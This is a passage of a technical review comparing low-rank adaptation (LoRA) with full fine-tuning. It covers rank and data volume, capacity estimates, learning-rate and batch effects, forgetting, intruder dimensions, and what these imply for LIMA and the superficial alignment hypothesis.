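Each extra direction gives the model more room to fit the training data, including patterns that occur there only by chance. *Tight Sample Complexity for Low-Rank Adaptation* (Arunan J, 2026) analyses the resulting trade-off between too low and too high a rank, for a matrix of width $d$ and $n$ training examples. The preprint assumes that the ideal update has an exact rank $r^*$ and that the error grows like the squared distance from that update. An adapter with a rank $r$ below $r^*$ has a permanent error of roughly half the sum of the squared singular values it leaves out. When $r$ is above $r^*$, training without a penalty leads to an excess error that grows in proportion to $rd/n$.

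With $d = 4{,}096$ and $n = 10{,}000$, raising the adapter's rank from 8 to 64 multiplies that second error by eight if the ideal rank $r^*$ is 8. A method that penalises the sum of the singular values avoids this increase and keeps the error near $r^*d/n$ at any adapter rank. Jang and colleagues' bound on the error for new data is compatible with this, since it depends on the number of examples and the size of the ideal update but not on the adapter's rank.

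Arunan J tested the prediction with 168 LoRA runs on two small language models. In all three combinations of model and task, the validation error first fell and then rose as the adapter rank increased, and the rise at high ranks was statistically significant in two of them. However, the theory is flawed because its lower bound implies that any method allowed to use rank $r$ must have an error of order $rd/n$, even when the ideal rank is smaller. A method can always return an update of lower rank than the maximum, and the implication also contradicts the preprint's own result for penalised training. Biderman and colleagues' results also don't suggest that high rank generally hurts performance, because their rank-256 adapters matched full fine-tuning on instruction data.

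The assumption that the ideal update has an exact rank is probably the least realistic one. If the strengths of the ideal update's directions fall off gradually, an extra direction is worth learning when half its squared strength exceeds the error added by estimating it, which is about $d/n$. More data reduces this error, so weaker directions become worth including. If the squared strengths fall as $1/i^2$, for instance, four times as much data doubles the best rank.

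## Adapters of fixed rank tested on growing amounts of data

To test how much rank a task needs, researchers train adapters of several ranks and a fully fine-tuned model on the same data, then repeat the comparison with more data. If larger datasets need updates of higher rank, all the adapters should match full fine-tuning on small datasets, and the lowest-rank adapters should be the first to perform worse than full fine-tuning as the data grow.

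An adapter's rank also sets its number of trainable parameters, so an adapter that falls behind may have too few directions in which to change the weights, too few parameters to store what it learns, or both. It may also learn more slowly, as the lower-rank adapters did in Jang and colleagues' experiments.

### Billions of tokens of code and mathematics

In an early, much-cited version of this test, Biderman and colleagues trained adapters of rank 16, 64 and 256 on the same data as their fully fine-tuned Llama-2-7B models. They tested the code models on HumanEval, a set of 164 short Python problems, and the mathematics models on GSM8K. The table shows the share of correct answers after different amounts of continued pretraining.

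| Method | Code, 1B tokens | Code, 4B | Code, 20B | Maths, 1B tokens | Maths, 4B | Maths, 20B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rank 16 | 0.141 | 0.154 | 0.162 | 0.161 | 0.165 | 0.158 |
| Rank 64 | 0.141 | 0.157 | 0.196 | 0.150 | 0.164 | 0.163 |
| Rank 256 | 0.143 | 0.159 | 0.224 | 0.140 | 0.193 | 0.202 |
| Full fine-tuning | 0.172 | 0.218 | 0.263 | 0.165 | 0.224 | 0.293 |

On code, the rank-256 adapter needed 20 billion tokens to match full fine-tuning on 4 billion. The lower ranks did worse, and on mathematics the rank-16 adapter was no better after 20 billion tokens than after 1 billion.

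The code results only partly fit the apparent pattern of a rank shortage that worsens with more data. The gap between rank 256 and full fine-tuning was largest at 4 billion tokens, at 0.059, and then shrank to 0.050, 0.044 and 0.039 at 8, 16 and 20 billion. The gap should keep growing if the adapter lacks the capacity to learn from more data, but it could shrink if the adapter is only learning slowly. The decrease from 0.059 to 0.039 is about three problems out of 164, so it may be chance. For rank 16, the gap grew to about 0.1 by 8 billion tokens and then stayed there.

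The mathematics runs are better evidence of a limit. GSM8K has far more problems than HumanEval, so its scores are less noisy. The gap for rank 256 grew from 0.031 at 4 billion tokens to 0.091 at 20 billion. But the mathematics dataset has only 14.7 billion tokens, so the last quarter of the run repeated text the model had already seen.

### Instruction data

Full fine-tuning had a much smaller advantage on instruction data. Biderman and colleagues trained on 73 million tokens of code instructions for up to 16 passes. The rank-256 adapter scored 0.498 on HumanEval after four passes, almost the same as the 0.497 that full fine-tuning reached after eight. Ranks 16 and 64 scored 0.358 and 0.417 after four passes. The match at rank 256 may slightly overstate LoRA's performance. When the researchers sampled more varied programs and counted a problem as solved if any attempt worked, full fine-tuning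 scored higher when fewer than 64 attempts were allowed.

On the mathematics instructions, the best GSM8K scores were 0.580 for rank 16, 0.624 for rank 64, 0.634 for rank 256 and 0.642 for full fine-tuning. Rank 64 nearly matched full fine-tuning here, but not on code. Biderman and colleagues suggest that mathematics problems written in English are closer to the pretraining data than code is. If so, the rank needed may depend on how unfamiliar the training data are as well as how much there is.

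Their broadest dataset was the Tülu-v2 mix, about 326,000 examples of conversation, reasoning, science, mathematics and code. GPT-4 graded the models' chat answers out of 10 on a benchmark of 80 two-turn conversations. The base model scored 2.74. After four passes over the data, the rank-16 adapter scored 6.00 and full fine-tuning scored 5.84. All the adapters were within one standard error of full fine-tuning. The ranks still differed in mathematics, where the best GSM8K scores were 0.280 for rank 16, 0.335 for rank 256 and 0.324 for full fine-tuning. Full fine-tuning did best after two passes, while the adapters generally needed about four.

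So a low rank was enough for chat quality, at least on a benchmark too small to detect modest differences, but not for everything in the same mix. These comparisons also extend training by repeating the same examples, so they don't show what a larger instruction dataset would do.

### Lower ranks leave the loss curve earlier

Thinking Machines varied the rank more widely, from 1 to 512, and trained for a single pass, so every step used new examples. It fine-tuned models from the Llama 3 and Qwen3 families on Tulu 3, a broad instruction mix, and on a subset of OpenThoughts 3, a reasoning dataset. For each rank, the company tried a range of learning rates and plotted the lowest loss any of them reached at each step.

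High-rank adapters and full fine-tuning followed almost the same curve, with loss falling linearly in the logarithm of the number of steps. Low- and medium-rank adapters followed this curve at first, then departed from it at a step that correlated with their rank. This is what one would expect if the rank a model needs increases with the amount of data. The two methods matched somewhat less closely on a model with 1 billion parameters, where high-rank adapters did better than full fine-tuning on one dataset and worse on the other.

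The loss of the low-rank adapters kept falling, but more slowly. An adapter that leaves the curve therefore learns less efficiently, but it may not have reached the best loss possible at its rank. This makes it hard to name the minimum rank for a dataset, because the answer depends on how much extra training is acceptable.

It also matters which weight matrices the adapters are applied to. In the same study, a rank-256 adapter on the attention matrices alone did worse than a rank-128 adapter on the MLP matrices alone, although both had about a quarter of a billion trainable parameters. Neither the rank nor the parameter count is enough to predict how well an adapter learns.

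Baseten (2025), a company that runs AI models for customers, found a similar result in a smaller test that trained a model to write clinical notes. Adapters of rank 1 and 4 began to fall behind full fine-tuning at 30,000 examples, while rank 8 and above kept up at every dataset size.

### An estimate of capacity in bits

Thinking Machines explains the departures from the curve by comparing how much information an adapter can store with how much the dataset contains. Earlier experiments on invented facts found that neural networks can store about 2 bits per parameter. An adapter on all layers of Llama-3.1-8B has about 3 million parameters per unit of rank, so an adapter of rank $r$ could store roughly

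$$2 \times 3{,}000{,}000 \times r = 6{,}000{,}000\, r \ \text{bits}$$

The total loss over a first pass through the dataset gives the length of a compressed copy of it, because a model's loss on a token is the number of bits needed to encode that token using the model's predictions. A typical loss is 0.69 nats (units based on natural logarithms), or 1 bit, per token. By this estimate, each unit of rank is enough for 6 million tokens.

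| Adapter rank | Trainable parameters | Tokens it could memorise |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 million | 6 million |
| 8 | 24 million | 48 million |
| 16 | 48 million | 96 million |
| 64 | 192 million | 384 million |
| 256 | 768 million | 1.5 billion |

One bit per token is an upper bound on what the adapter has to store, since it is enough to memorise the dataset perfectly. Much of a text is unpredictable detail, such as which of two equally good words the writer chose, and a model can do well on new text without storing such detail from its training data.

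One can make a rough estimate of the learnable part from the shape of the loss curve. Suppose the loss after $t$ tokens is $L(t) = a - b \ln t$, the straight line against the logarithm of training time that Thinking Machines observed. The loss that remains at the end, $L(T)$, is what the model never learned to predict. The excess over that level, added up during training, is

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} \big( L(t) - L(T) \big) = b \sum_{t=1}^{T} \ln \frac{T}{t} \approx bT$$

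The learnable information is then about $b$ bits per token instead of 1. For example, if the loss fell by 0.02 bits each time training became 2.7 times longer, an adapter could handle 50 times as many tokens as the table shows. The learnable information still grows in proportion to the data, so the rank at which an adapter runs out of capacity would too, but with a much smaller constant.

The estimate of the adapter's capacity is also optimistic. The figure of 2 bits per parameter comes from very long training on facts designed for the purpose, and an adapter that sees each example once may store far less. Because both estimates are too high, comparing them can't give a reliable minimum rank. Thinking Machines accordingly calls the capacity that supervised learning needs an open question.

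Published comparisons show how loose the estimate is. On Llama-2-7B, an adapter has about 2.5 million parameters per unit of rank, so rank 16 could store 80 million bits and rank 64 could store 320 million. Yet adapters of both ranks fell well short of full fine-tuning when trained on Biderman and colleagues' code instructions, which have 73 million tokens. By the same estimate, 20 billion tokens of code would need a rank of about 4,000. Full fine-tuning would also lack the capacity for that much data, because the model's attention and MLP matrices have 6.5 billion weights, which could store only 13 billion bits.

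Baseten's result fits the estimate surprisingly well. Its examples have about 1,000 output tokens each, so 30,000 of them contain about 30 million tokens. For a model the size of Llama-3.1-8B, that is between the limits for rank 4 (24 million) and rank 8 (48 million), and the company saw the change between those two ranks. However, an upper bound shouldn't predict the exact point of failure, so the match could well be a coincidence.

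### Rank sweeps on 5,000 examples

Differences between ranks can also appear long before an adapter could run out of storage. In *Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning*, O'Neill, Jayasekara and Partridge (2026) tested ranks 8 to 128 on Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B, using two customer datasets, leasing and docs, with 5,000 examples each. The table compares each rank's validation loss (the error on unseen examples) with that of rank 64 across the four combinations of model and dataset.

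| Adapter rank | Validation loss compared with rank 64, in nats |
|---|---|
| 8 | 0.006 to 0.010 worse |
| 16 | 0.003 to 0.006 worse |
| 32 | 0.0009 to 0.0028 worse |
| 128 | 0.0008 better to 0.0004 worse |

The benefit of extra rank levels off at around 64. Limited storage doesn't explain this, because the leasing dataset has about 1.1 million answer tokens and the docs dataset about 15 million, while a rank-8 adapter on these models could store more than 30 million bits by the estimate above. O'Neill and colleagues fixed the learning rate at a value tuned for rank 64, so the lower ranks may have done worse only because that rate suited them slightly less well. Even at rank 8, the penalty is no more than 0.01 nats, and they treat learning rates that come within 0.01 nats of the best as practically equivalent.

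The sweep used a fixed amount of data, so it can't show whether the plateau would move to higher ranks on larger datasets. In another experiment, O'Neill and colleagues increased the data from 5,000 to 15,000 examples, but only with rank-64 adapters. This lowered the validation loss by about 20% on leasing and 8% on a third dataset. The drop on leasing was at least 0.06 nats, six times the largest increase in loss from using rank 8. For datasets of this size, collecting more examples would help far more than raising the rank.

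They also compared rank-64 adapters with full fine-tuning on four datasets and nine models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters. Full fine-tuning had an equal or lower loss in all 72 comparisons, but the adapters achieved a median of 98% of its improvement over the base model. At the default settings, the average gap shrank from 0.008 nats on the smallest model to 0.003 on the largest. Rank 64 is a smaller share of the maximum rank in a larger model, so if a task needed a fixed share of the directions, the gap should have grown with model size.

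### Settings that can look like a shortage of rank

#### The scaling constant

LoRA multiplies the adapter by $\alpha/r$. Thinking Machines used $\alpha = 32$ at every rank, while Biderman and colleagues used $\alpha = 2r$. The choice matters from the first step, which changes the weights in proportion to $\alpha$ times the learning rate. One of the two adapter matrices starts at zero, and the first step gives each of the $r$ terms in their product a change of the same expected size. The sum of these changes grows with $r$, and dividing by $r$ cancels that growth.

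With $\alpha$ fixed, adapters of all ranks therefore learn at the same speed at first. Thinking Machines found the early learning curves so similar that the company suspected a bug, and the best learning rate varied by less than a factor of two between rank 4 and rank 512. With $\alpha = 2r$ and a shared learning rate, a rank-256 adapter initially learns 16 times faster than a rank-16 one. The table converts the learning rates in Biderman and colleagues' continued pretraining to their equivalents at $\alpha = 32$.

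| Adapter rank | $\alpha$ | Code, equivalent learning rate | Maths, equivalent learning rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 32 | 0.00001 | 0.00004 |
| 64 | 128 | 0.00004 | 0.00016 |
| 256 | 512 | 0.00016 | 0.00064 |

Biderman and colleagues searched for the best LoRA learning rate at $\alpha = 32$, using two passes over the instruction data, and found 0.0005 for code and 0.0002 for mathematics. The best rates for continued pretraining are probably lower, and the conversion is exact only at the start of training. Even so, the rank-16 code adapter very likely learned too slowly, so differences in step size may explain some of the ordering by rank on code.

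The mathematics results are harder to explain this way. The rank-64 adapter on mathematics had the same equivalent rate as the rank-256 adapter on code, but it made no progress between 4 and 20 billion tokens. The rank-256 adapter had a high rate and fell further and further behind.

The best $\alpha$ also differed between studies. For a rank-256 adapter on code instructions, Biderman and colleagues found that 512 beat 256 and 32 at every learning rate they tried. Thinking Machines couldn't improve on 32. O'Neill and colleagues found 32 better than 16 or 64 at rank 64, but they kept the learning rate fixed, so a larger $\alpha$ also meant larger steps. Raising $\alpha$ while lowering the learning rate still changes training, because the adapter matrix that starts with random values changes more slowly. The results could differ because this helps in some runs and not in others, or because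 the studies used different optimisers.

#### Learning rate and schedule

All three groups agree that LoRA needs a much higher learning rate than full fine-tuning. Thinking Machines found that the best rate for LoRA is about 10 times as high, roughly matching what Biderman and colleagues found on instruction data, while O'Neill and colleagues put it at about 33 times. The difference may come from the schedule, since Thinking Machines kept the rate constant and O'Neill and colleagues lowered it gradually until the end of training.

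O'Neill and colleagues repeated some runs with a constant learning rate. At 0.001, their best rate for LoRA, the loss was on average 0.045 nats higher than with the original schedule. At 0.0003, the two schedules were about equal. The best constant rate is therefore near 0.0003, which is 10 times their best rate for full fine-tuning.

The code pretraining runs of Biderman and colleagues are the exception, since they used the same learning rate, 0.00001, for LoRA and full fine-tuning. In the mathematics runs, LoRA's rate was four times higher than full fine-tuning's. Comparing the two methods at equal rates puts LoRA at a disadvantage, especially at low rank when $\alpha = 2r$.

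#### Batch size

Large batches can also make LoRA perform worse relative to full fine-tuning. On 10,000 examples from OpenThoughts 3, Thinking Machines found that the gap between the two grew with the batch size and didn't depend on the rank. The company therefore attributes the gap to training a product of two matrices instead of the whole matrix.

Lee and Lee (2026), in *Beware of the Batch Size*, trained Llama-2-7B adapters on 100,000 mathematics examples and chose the best learning rate for each batch size. Changing the batch size alone moved accuracy on GSM8K by more than 10 percentage points. That is more than the 6 points between rank 16 and full fine-tuning in Biderman and colleagues' mathematics instruction runs, which used batches of 768 examples. (In Lee and Lee's main experiment, larger batches also meant fewer steps, which accounts for some of the effect.)

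The best batch size hardly changed between rank 32 and rank 256, but larger datasets tolerated larger batches. If a test adds data while keeping a large batch size fixed, the batch size would hurt the adapter's performance most on the smallest dataset, which could hide a shortage of rank that appears as the data grows. Lee and Lee also found little benefit from raising the rank beyond a certain point.

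#### Loss or benchmarks

Thinking Machines measured loss, while Biderman and colleagues measured correct answers. Loss averages over every token, so it can reveal tiny differences, but many tokens have little to do with whether an answer is right. A benchmark such as HumanEval measures what people want from the model, but it contains few programming problems and counts a program with one wrong character as a failure.

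O'Neill and colleagues found that, for a given model, dataset and training method, lower loss generally went with better scores from the graders that customers use in production. That supports using loss to choose among LoRA runs, but doesn't establish that loss is a fair way to compare LoRA with full fine-tuning. In their experiments with repeated passes over the data, LoRA matched or beat full fine-tuning on the graded tasks, even though full fine-tuning had lower loss in all 72 comparisons. The differences in loss were probably too small to affect task performance.

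The code instruction results are uncertain in the other direction. Ranks 16 and 64 had much lower HumanEval scores, but without comparable loss curves it isn't clear whether they had learned much less about the data or made slightly more errors in programs that have to be entirely correct. Settling this would require tuning the learning rate and batch size separately for each rank and each amount of data, then reporting both loss and accuracy.

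### Forgetting by rank and training length

Fine-tuning on one subject can make a model worse at others. Biderman and colleagues measured this forgetting by the model's average score on three multiple-choice tests of common sense and school science, none of which includes programming or mathematics problems. The table shows the first and last scores, and a larger fall means more forgetting.

| Training data and length | Rank 16 | Rank 64 | Rank 256 | Full fine-tuning |
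|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code, 0.25B to 20B tokens | 0.645 to 0.635 | 0.646 to 0.626 | 0.644 to 0.617 | 0.625 to 0.545 |
| Maths, 0.25B to 20B tokens | 0.640 to 0.637 | 0.640 to 0.627 | 0.638 to 0.616 | 0.634 to 0.618 |
| Code instructions, 1 to 16 passes | 0.653 to 0.609 | 0.652 to 0.510 | 0.655 to 0.517 | 0.595 to 0.414 |
| Maths instructions, 1 to 16 passes | 0.628 to 0.596 | 0.617 to 0.568 | 0.613 to 0.567 | 0.598 to 0.559 |
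| Tülu-v2 mix, 2 to 6 passes | 0.650 to 0.657 | 0.649 to 0.647 | 0.653 to 0.629 | 0.660 to 0.621 |

Forgetting generally increased with longer training and with higher rank. Full fine-tuning caused far more forgetting than any adapter on code, but about as much as a rank-256 adapter on mathematics. The mathematics pages are mostly English prose, which may have helped both models keep their general abilities.

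The number of training tokens predicts forgetting poorly. Under full fine-tuning, sixteen passes over the code instructions (about 1.2 billion tokens) caused more forgetting than 20 billion tokens of raw code. The learning rate may be one reason, since the best rate found for full fine-tuning on code instructions was five times the rate used for raw code.

### Rank, update size and learning change together

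The forgetting in this table could come from the high rank of the update, from how far the weights moved, or from how much of the new subject the model learned. Raising the adapter's rank probably increases the other two as well, since a higher-rank adapter has more parameters and, with $\alpha = 2r$, starts with larger steps. Longer training also increases all three. Biderman and colleagues don't report how far the weights moved, and the size of an update can do harm by itself, since random updates as large as a real one ruined a small model in Altaf's test.

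When trained on code, LoRA retained more general ability than full fine-tuning for about the same amount learned, as measured by HumanEval. On code instructions, the rank-256 adapter after four passes and the fully fine-tuned model after eight had the same HumanEval score, but the adapter scored 0.631 on the general tests and the fully fine-tuned model scored 0.446. On raw code, HumanEval scores were nearly equal for rank 256 at 20 billion tokens, which scored 0.617 on the general tests, and full fine-tuning at 4 billion, which scored 0.599.

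The result for mathematics was the opposite. After 4 billion tokens, the fully fine-tuned model had a GSM8K score of 0.224 and a general score of 0.629. The rank-256 adapter did best after 16 billion tokens, but its scores of 0.203 and 0.620 were both lower. Biderman and colleagues conclude that LoRA seems to offer the better trade-off for code and full fine-tuning for mathematics.

In *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning*, Shuttleworth and colleagues controlled for the difference in learning more directly, by fine-tuning RoBERTa on six classification tasks until LoRA and full fine-tuning had equivalent accuracy. They then measured how well each model still predicted missing words in text like its pretraining data. LoRA forgot less on all six tasks, so learning less can't be the whole explanation for its lower forgetting. However, the tasks were easy, the model was small, and the updates could still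 differ in both size and rank. Comparing updates of different rank but the same size and accuracy could separate the effects of size and rank.

### Intruder dimensions

The rank of an update is also too coarse a measure to explain everything LoRA does to a model. Shuttleworth and colleagues measured the effective rank of the updates and found it couldn't account for the differences in behaviour. They looked instead at the singular directions of the whole weight matrix after fine-tuning. After full fine-tuning, nearly all of the ten strongest directions in each matrix closely resembled directions in the pretrained matrix, whereas some of the strongest directions after LoRA were new.

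They call such a direction an intruder dimension. The definition compares a direction $y_j$ of the fine-tuned matrix with every direction $x_i$ of the pretrained one, and counts $y_j$ as an intruder if

$$\max_i \cos(y_j, x_i) < \epsilon$$

where the cosine is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones, and $\epsilon$ is a chosen threshold. Shuttleworth and colleagues found intruders in Biderman and colleagues' Llama-2-7B adapters up to rank 256. A rank-2,048 adapter trained on mathematics had none among its strongest directions and looked much like full fine-tuning.

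The cap on rank helps to explain this. If an update has size $F$ (the square root of its energy) and rank $r$, its strongest direction has a strength of at least $F/\sqrt{r}$. At rank 16, that is a quarter of the total size. In a full update with a stable rank of 400, the strongest direction has only one-twentieth of the total size. For an update of the same size, a low-rank adapter must make much larger changes along a few directions, so those directions are more likely to be among the strongest in the matrix.

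To test whether intruders cause forgetting, Shuttleworth and colleagues weakened the strongest one in each matrix after training. In a rank-256 Llama-2-7B adapter trained on mathematics instructions, reducing these intruders to 30% of their original strength undid a third of the forgetting and lowered test accuracy by only 0.1%. Weakening a neighbouring pretrained direction of similar strength instead increased forgetting. This is good evidence that intruders cause some of LoRA's forgetting and that the task doesn't require their full strength.

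Intruder dimensions don't explain why full fine-tuning usually forgets more than adapter training, because full fine-tuning produces almost none of them. The two methods seem to damage old abilities in different ways. Full fine-tuning may do so through many small changes, though these experiments don't test that.

LoRA's advantage also depends on the training settings. In RoBERTa runs with rank 8, higher learning rates produced more intruders and more forgetting, and at the highest rates LoRA forgot more than full fine-tuning. Adapters with $\alpha = 8$ had the same task accuracy as those with $\alpha = 2r$ but forgot more, and had intruders even at very high rank. The number of intruders grew with the size of the fine-tuning dataset and then levelled off.

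These effects may help to reconcile Biderman and colleagues' results with those of O'Neill and colleagues, who found that general instruction-following ability declined by similar amounts under rank-64 LoRA and full fine-tuning as the number of passes rose. O'Neill and colleagues trained their adapters at 33 times the learning rate of full fine-tuning, which could have cancelled LoRA's usual benefit. They also tested written answers to instructions instead of multiple-choice questions. The learning rate clearly mattered in one of their runs on Qwen3-8B, where the instruction-following score was 0.15 after eight passes at a constant rate and 0.39 when the rate fell during training.

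Shuttleworth and colleagues trained RoBERTa on six tasks in a row, using either full fine-tuning or LoRA. In the LoRA runs, they merged the adapter into the weights after each task and started a new one. Both methods initially performed equally well on the first task, but the LoRA models lost that performance much faster as training continued on the other tasks, and the lowest ranks lost the most. Each new adapter had added more intruder dimensions to the weights. A series of low-rank updates can therefore do more damage than full fine-tuning on the same tasks, even though the sum of six rank-16 updates can't exceed rank 96.

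## What this implies for LIMA and for large post-training runs

Weight updates have mostly had higher rank after longer training, and low-rank adapters fall behind full fine-tuning sooner when there is more to learn. These findings don't establish that tuning a model on a thousand examples makes a low-rank change, or that post-training on a million makes a high-rank one. The best-known thousand-example dataset is LIMA ("Less Is More for Alignment"), which is also where the superficial alignment hypothesis comes from. Even so, the rank of a LIMA update may not show how deep alignment goes.

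### A thousand examples

In *LIMA*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned the 65-billion-parameter version of Meta's language model LLaMA on 1,000 prompt-answer pairs, without reinforcement learning. They took 400 pairs from Stack Exchange, 200 from wikiHow, 150 from a Reddit forum for short fiction and 50 from an existing collection of language tasks, and wrote the other 200 themselves.

LIMA reports a total of roughly 750,000 training tokens, and multiplying its example counts by their average lengths gives about 760,000. The wikiHow articles are so long that they supply about half of the answer tokens.

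Zhou and colleagues trained LIMA for 15 passes over the data in batches of 32. They picked a checkpoint by hand from between the 5th and 10th pass because validation perplexity, a measure of prediction error, did not track the quality of the answers. One pass takes only 31 steps, so the chosen model had trained for about 160 to 310 steps.

Crowd workers then compared LIMA's answers with those of other models on 300 prompts. They rated LIMA's answer as equal or better 43% of the time against GPT-4, 46% against Claude, 58% against Google's Bard and 65% against OpenAI's DaVinci003, all as of April 2023. They preferred GPT-4's answer in the other 57% of comparisons with GPT-4. LIMA also tended to beat a version of the same LLaMA model trained on Alpaca's 52,000 examples.

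The results on safety were weaker. The training set had 13 examples of how to handle harmful requests. LIMA responded safely to 80% of 30 sensitive prompts, but to only 6 of the 10 with malicious intent.

Zhou and colleagues take the overall result as strong support for the superficial alignment hypothesis, which holds that a model learns nearly all its knowledge and capabilities in pretraining, and that alignment teaches it which formats to use when talking to people. If that is right, a fairly small set of examples should be enough to tune a pretrained model. The hypothesis does not predict the rank of the weight update.

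### How much larger other datasets are

Most developers train on far more examples than LIMA has. According to *s1* (Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues, 2025), DeepSeek's distilled R1 models were trained on 800,000 reasoning examples. The table compares this dataset with LIMA, Alpaca and three datasets already described.

| Training data | Examples |
|---|---|
| LIMA | 1,000 |
| Alpaca | 52,000 |
| Tülu-v2 mix | 326,000 |
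| DeepSeek-R1 distillation | 800,000 |
| Qwen2.5 instruct models | over 1,000,000 |
| Olmo 3 instruct models | 2,150,000 |

Token counts are harder to compare because examples can range from chat answers of a few hundred tokens to reasoning traces of many thousands. If its examples averaged 750 tokens, as LIMA's do, the Olmo 3 dataset would have about 1.6 billion tokens, roughly 2,000 times as many as LIMA.

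### What the capacity estimate gives

Thinking Machines' estimate of adapter capacity, which sets 2 bits of storage per trainable parameter against about 1 bit per token of text, turns these volumes into ranks. The 2-bit figure comes from Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, who trained models on controlled sets of simple facts, such as a country and its capital. According to Thinking Machines, a rank-256 adapter on all layers of Llama-3.1-8B has 0.70 billion parameters, so each unit of rank adds 2.7 million parameters and 5.5 million bits. The rank that could memorise $N$ tokens is then

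$$r \approx \frac{N}{5{,}500{,}000}$$

| Training data | Tokens | Adapter rank that could memorise it |
|---|---|---|
| LIMA | 750,000 | 1 |
| Code instructions used by Biderman and colleagues | 73 million | 14 |
| A billion-token SFT dataset | 1 billion | about 180 |
| Olmo 3 instruct data, at 750 tokens per example | 1.6 billion | about 300 |
| StarCoder-Python subset | 20 billion | none |

LIMA would fill about a seventh of a rank-1 adapter's capacity. For 20 billion tokens, the formula gives a rank of about 3,700, but an adapter of that rank would have 10 billion trainable parameters, more than the model itself has. By the same estimate, the whole model could store only about 16 billion bits.

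These ranks are rough upper bounds for memorising a dataset, and they don't guarantee that an adapter will keep up with full fine-tuning.

The ranks also do not predict what a decomposition of a full update would show. For Altaf's instruction run on Qwen2.5-0.5B, where each unit of adapter rank adds about 0.55 million parameters, the formula gives an estimate of rank 2 for an adapter that could memorise the run's 1.75 million tokens. Yet the full update needed about 485 directions in an 896-wide matrix to capture 90% of its energy, more than 200 times the estimate.

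*Bits That Count* proposes a measure closer to what a model learns, called "excess description length", which counts the bits of predictive information the model absorbs during fine-tuning. It also reports limits, in terms of data and parameter count, that predict when LoRA will do worse than full fine-tuning. A measurement like this could replace the assumption of 1 bit per token, but it would still describe the rank a task needs, not the rank of a full update.

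### Would a LIMA update have low rank?

Nobody appears to have published a rank measurement of a model trained on LIMA's data, so the answer has to come from other runs.

Some evidence suggests that LIMA's weight update has a fairly low rank. Rank rose with more training in the Llama experiment and in Altaf's longer code runs, and LIMA trained for only 160 to 310 steps, fewer than almost any run with a measured rank. In a small model, full fine-tuning to change a single fact produced updates with fewer than 40 directions.

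The evidence for a high-rank update is stronger. At the first StarCoder checkpoint, after about 318 steps, the ranks were already 10 to 100 times those of typical adapters. After 570 steps of Altaf's preference tuning, the 90% energy rank was 54% of the maximum. His instruction runs processed about 5 million tokens over three passes, and LIMA had processed 4 to 8 million by its chosen checkpoint. LIMA's prompts are also deliberately diverse, unlike the data used to edit a single fact.

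Altaf's two models allow a rough estimate of the rank of LIMA's attention updates. The attention matrices of LLaMA 65B are 8,192 wide, and a random matrix of that size would need about 4,200 directions to hold 90% of its energy. On Altaf's models, the instruction-tuning updates needed 67% and 76% as many directions as noise would. The same fractions would give LIMA's attention updates a rank of about 2,800 to 3,200. This estimate could be far off, because it extrapolates from models less than a hundredth of the size and from runs with at least six times as many steps. But it would have to be about 50 times too high for the updates to fit in an adapter of rank 64.

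#### Ten passes over the same examples

Repeating a small dataset adds steps without adding text, and this could even raise the rank. In the model of drift and random steps, fresh data give an update of roughly $TD + \sqrt{T}N$ after $T$ steps, because the random parts partly cancel. With repeated data, each example pushes the weights in much the same way on every pass, so its part of the update builds up instead of cancelling. After $E$ passes of $n$ steps each,

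$$\Delta W \approx E n D + E \sqrt{n} N$$

For the same total number of steps, the energy of the random part relative to the drift is then $E$ times larger. Ten passes over LIMA could therefore produce a more diffuse update than one pass over 10,000 different examples, which takes about as many steps.

This simple model leaves out saturation. As the network memorises an answer, that answer's gradient shrinks, and later passes add less. LIMA's training also used dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network and so makes the gradients differ between passes.

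Running both versions on one open model would show which effect is larger. The weights would have to stay in 32-bit precision, because rounding to bf16 would seriously distort the update. At LIMA's learning rate, a random walk of 310 steps moves a typical weight by about 0.00013, which is roughly the gap between neighbouring bf16 numbers near 0.02.

#### Large runs

The other half of the inference, that large runs give high-rank updates, fits most of the released models better, but some large runs produce concentrated updates. The Qwen2.5-1.5B Instruct update came from a recipe with more than a million examples, yet its stable rank, as a share of the maximum, is only about half that of the update from Altaf's 10,000-example run on Qwen2.5-0.5B.

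### More data keeps helping on some tasks

Test scores are a more direct way than rank to find out whether a thousand examples are enough. Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024), in *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, fine-tuned models from the Llama 2, Llama 3 and Mistral families on increasing numbers of examples, from 100 up to about 10,000. They tested mathematics, coding, instruction following and questions that take several steps of reasoning. On each task, accuracy $P$ rose with the number of examples $D$ approximately as a power law:

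$$P \propto D^{1/b}$$

Every tenfold increase in data therefore multiplies accuracy by the same factor. This can't continue forever, because accuracy can't exceed 100%. The experiments also use less data than current SFT datasets contain, but they show no sign that performance levels off after the first thousand examples.

The researchers also trained one copy of Llama-3-8B on LIMA's data and another on the same number of examples written for a particular task, then used GPT-4o to choose the better answer.

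| | Mathematics (GSM8K) | Multi-step questions (SubQA) |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, LIMA data | 14.7% | 21% |
| Accuracy, task data | 46.5% | 36% |
| GPT-4o preferred the LIMA model | 84.4% | 20% |
| GPT-4o preferred the task model | 0.24% | 57% |

On mathematics, GPT-4o overwhelmingly preferred the model that was right less than a third as often as the other model. A chat-style answer can be more pleasant to read even when it is wrong. This result weakens the original case for the hypothesis, which rested mostly on people's preferences between answers, with GPT-4's judgments as a check.

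Raghavendra and colleagues then used GPT-4o to sort the wrong answers by type of mistake. Formatting mistakes mostly stopped falling after 100 examples, while reasoning mistakes continued to fall with more data. This fits the hypothesis for style but not for reasoning.

Raghavendra and colleagues test a stricter hypothesis than LIMA's, though. In their version, a model learns its knowledge "entirely" in pretraining, and a small number of examples can saturate its performance. Zhou and colleagues wrote "almost entirely" in LIMA and claimed only that a small set could tune a model sufficiently. Raghavendra and colleagues also allow that training may improve how well a model applies reasoning it already has. If so, the gains from more data would reflect better use of existing abilities rather than new ones.

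These gains also don't imply a higher-rank update. The extra examples may add useful directions or set the strengths of the existing ones more accurately. Raghavendra and colleagues measured only performance, so we can't tell from their results which happened.

### Small sets of reasoning examples

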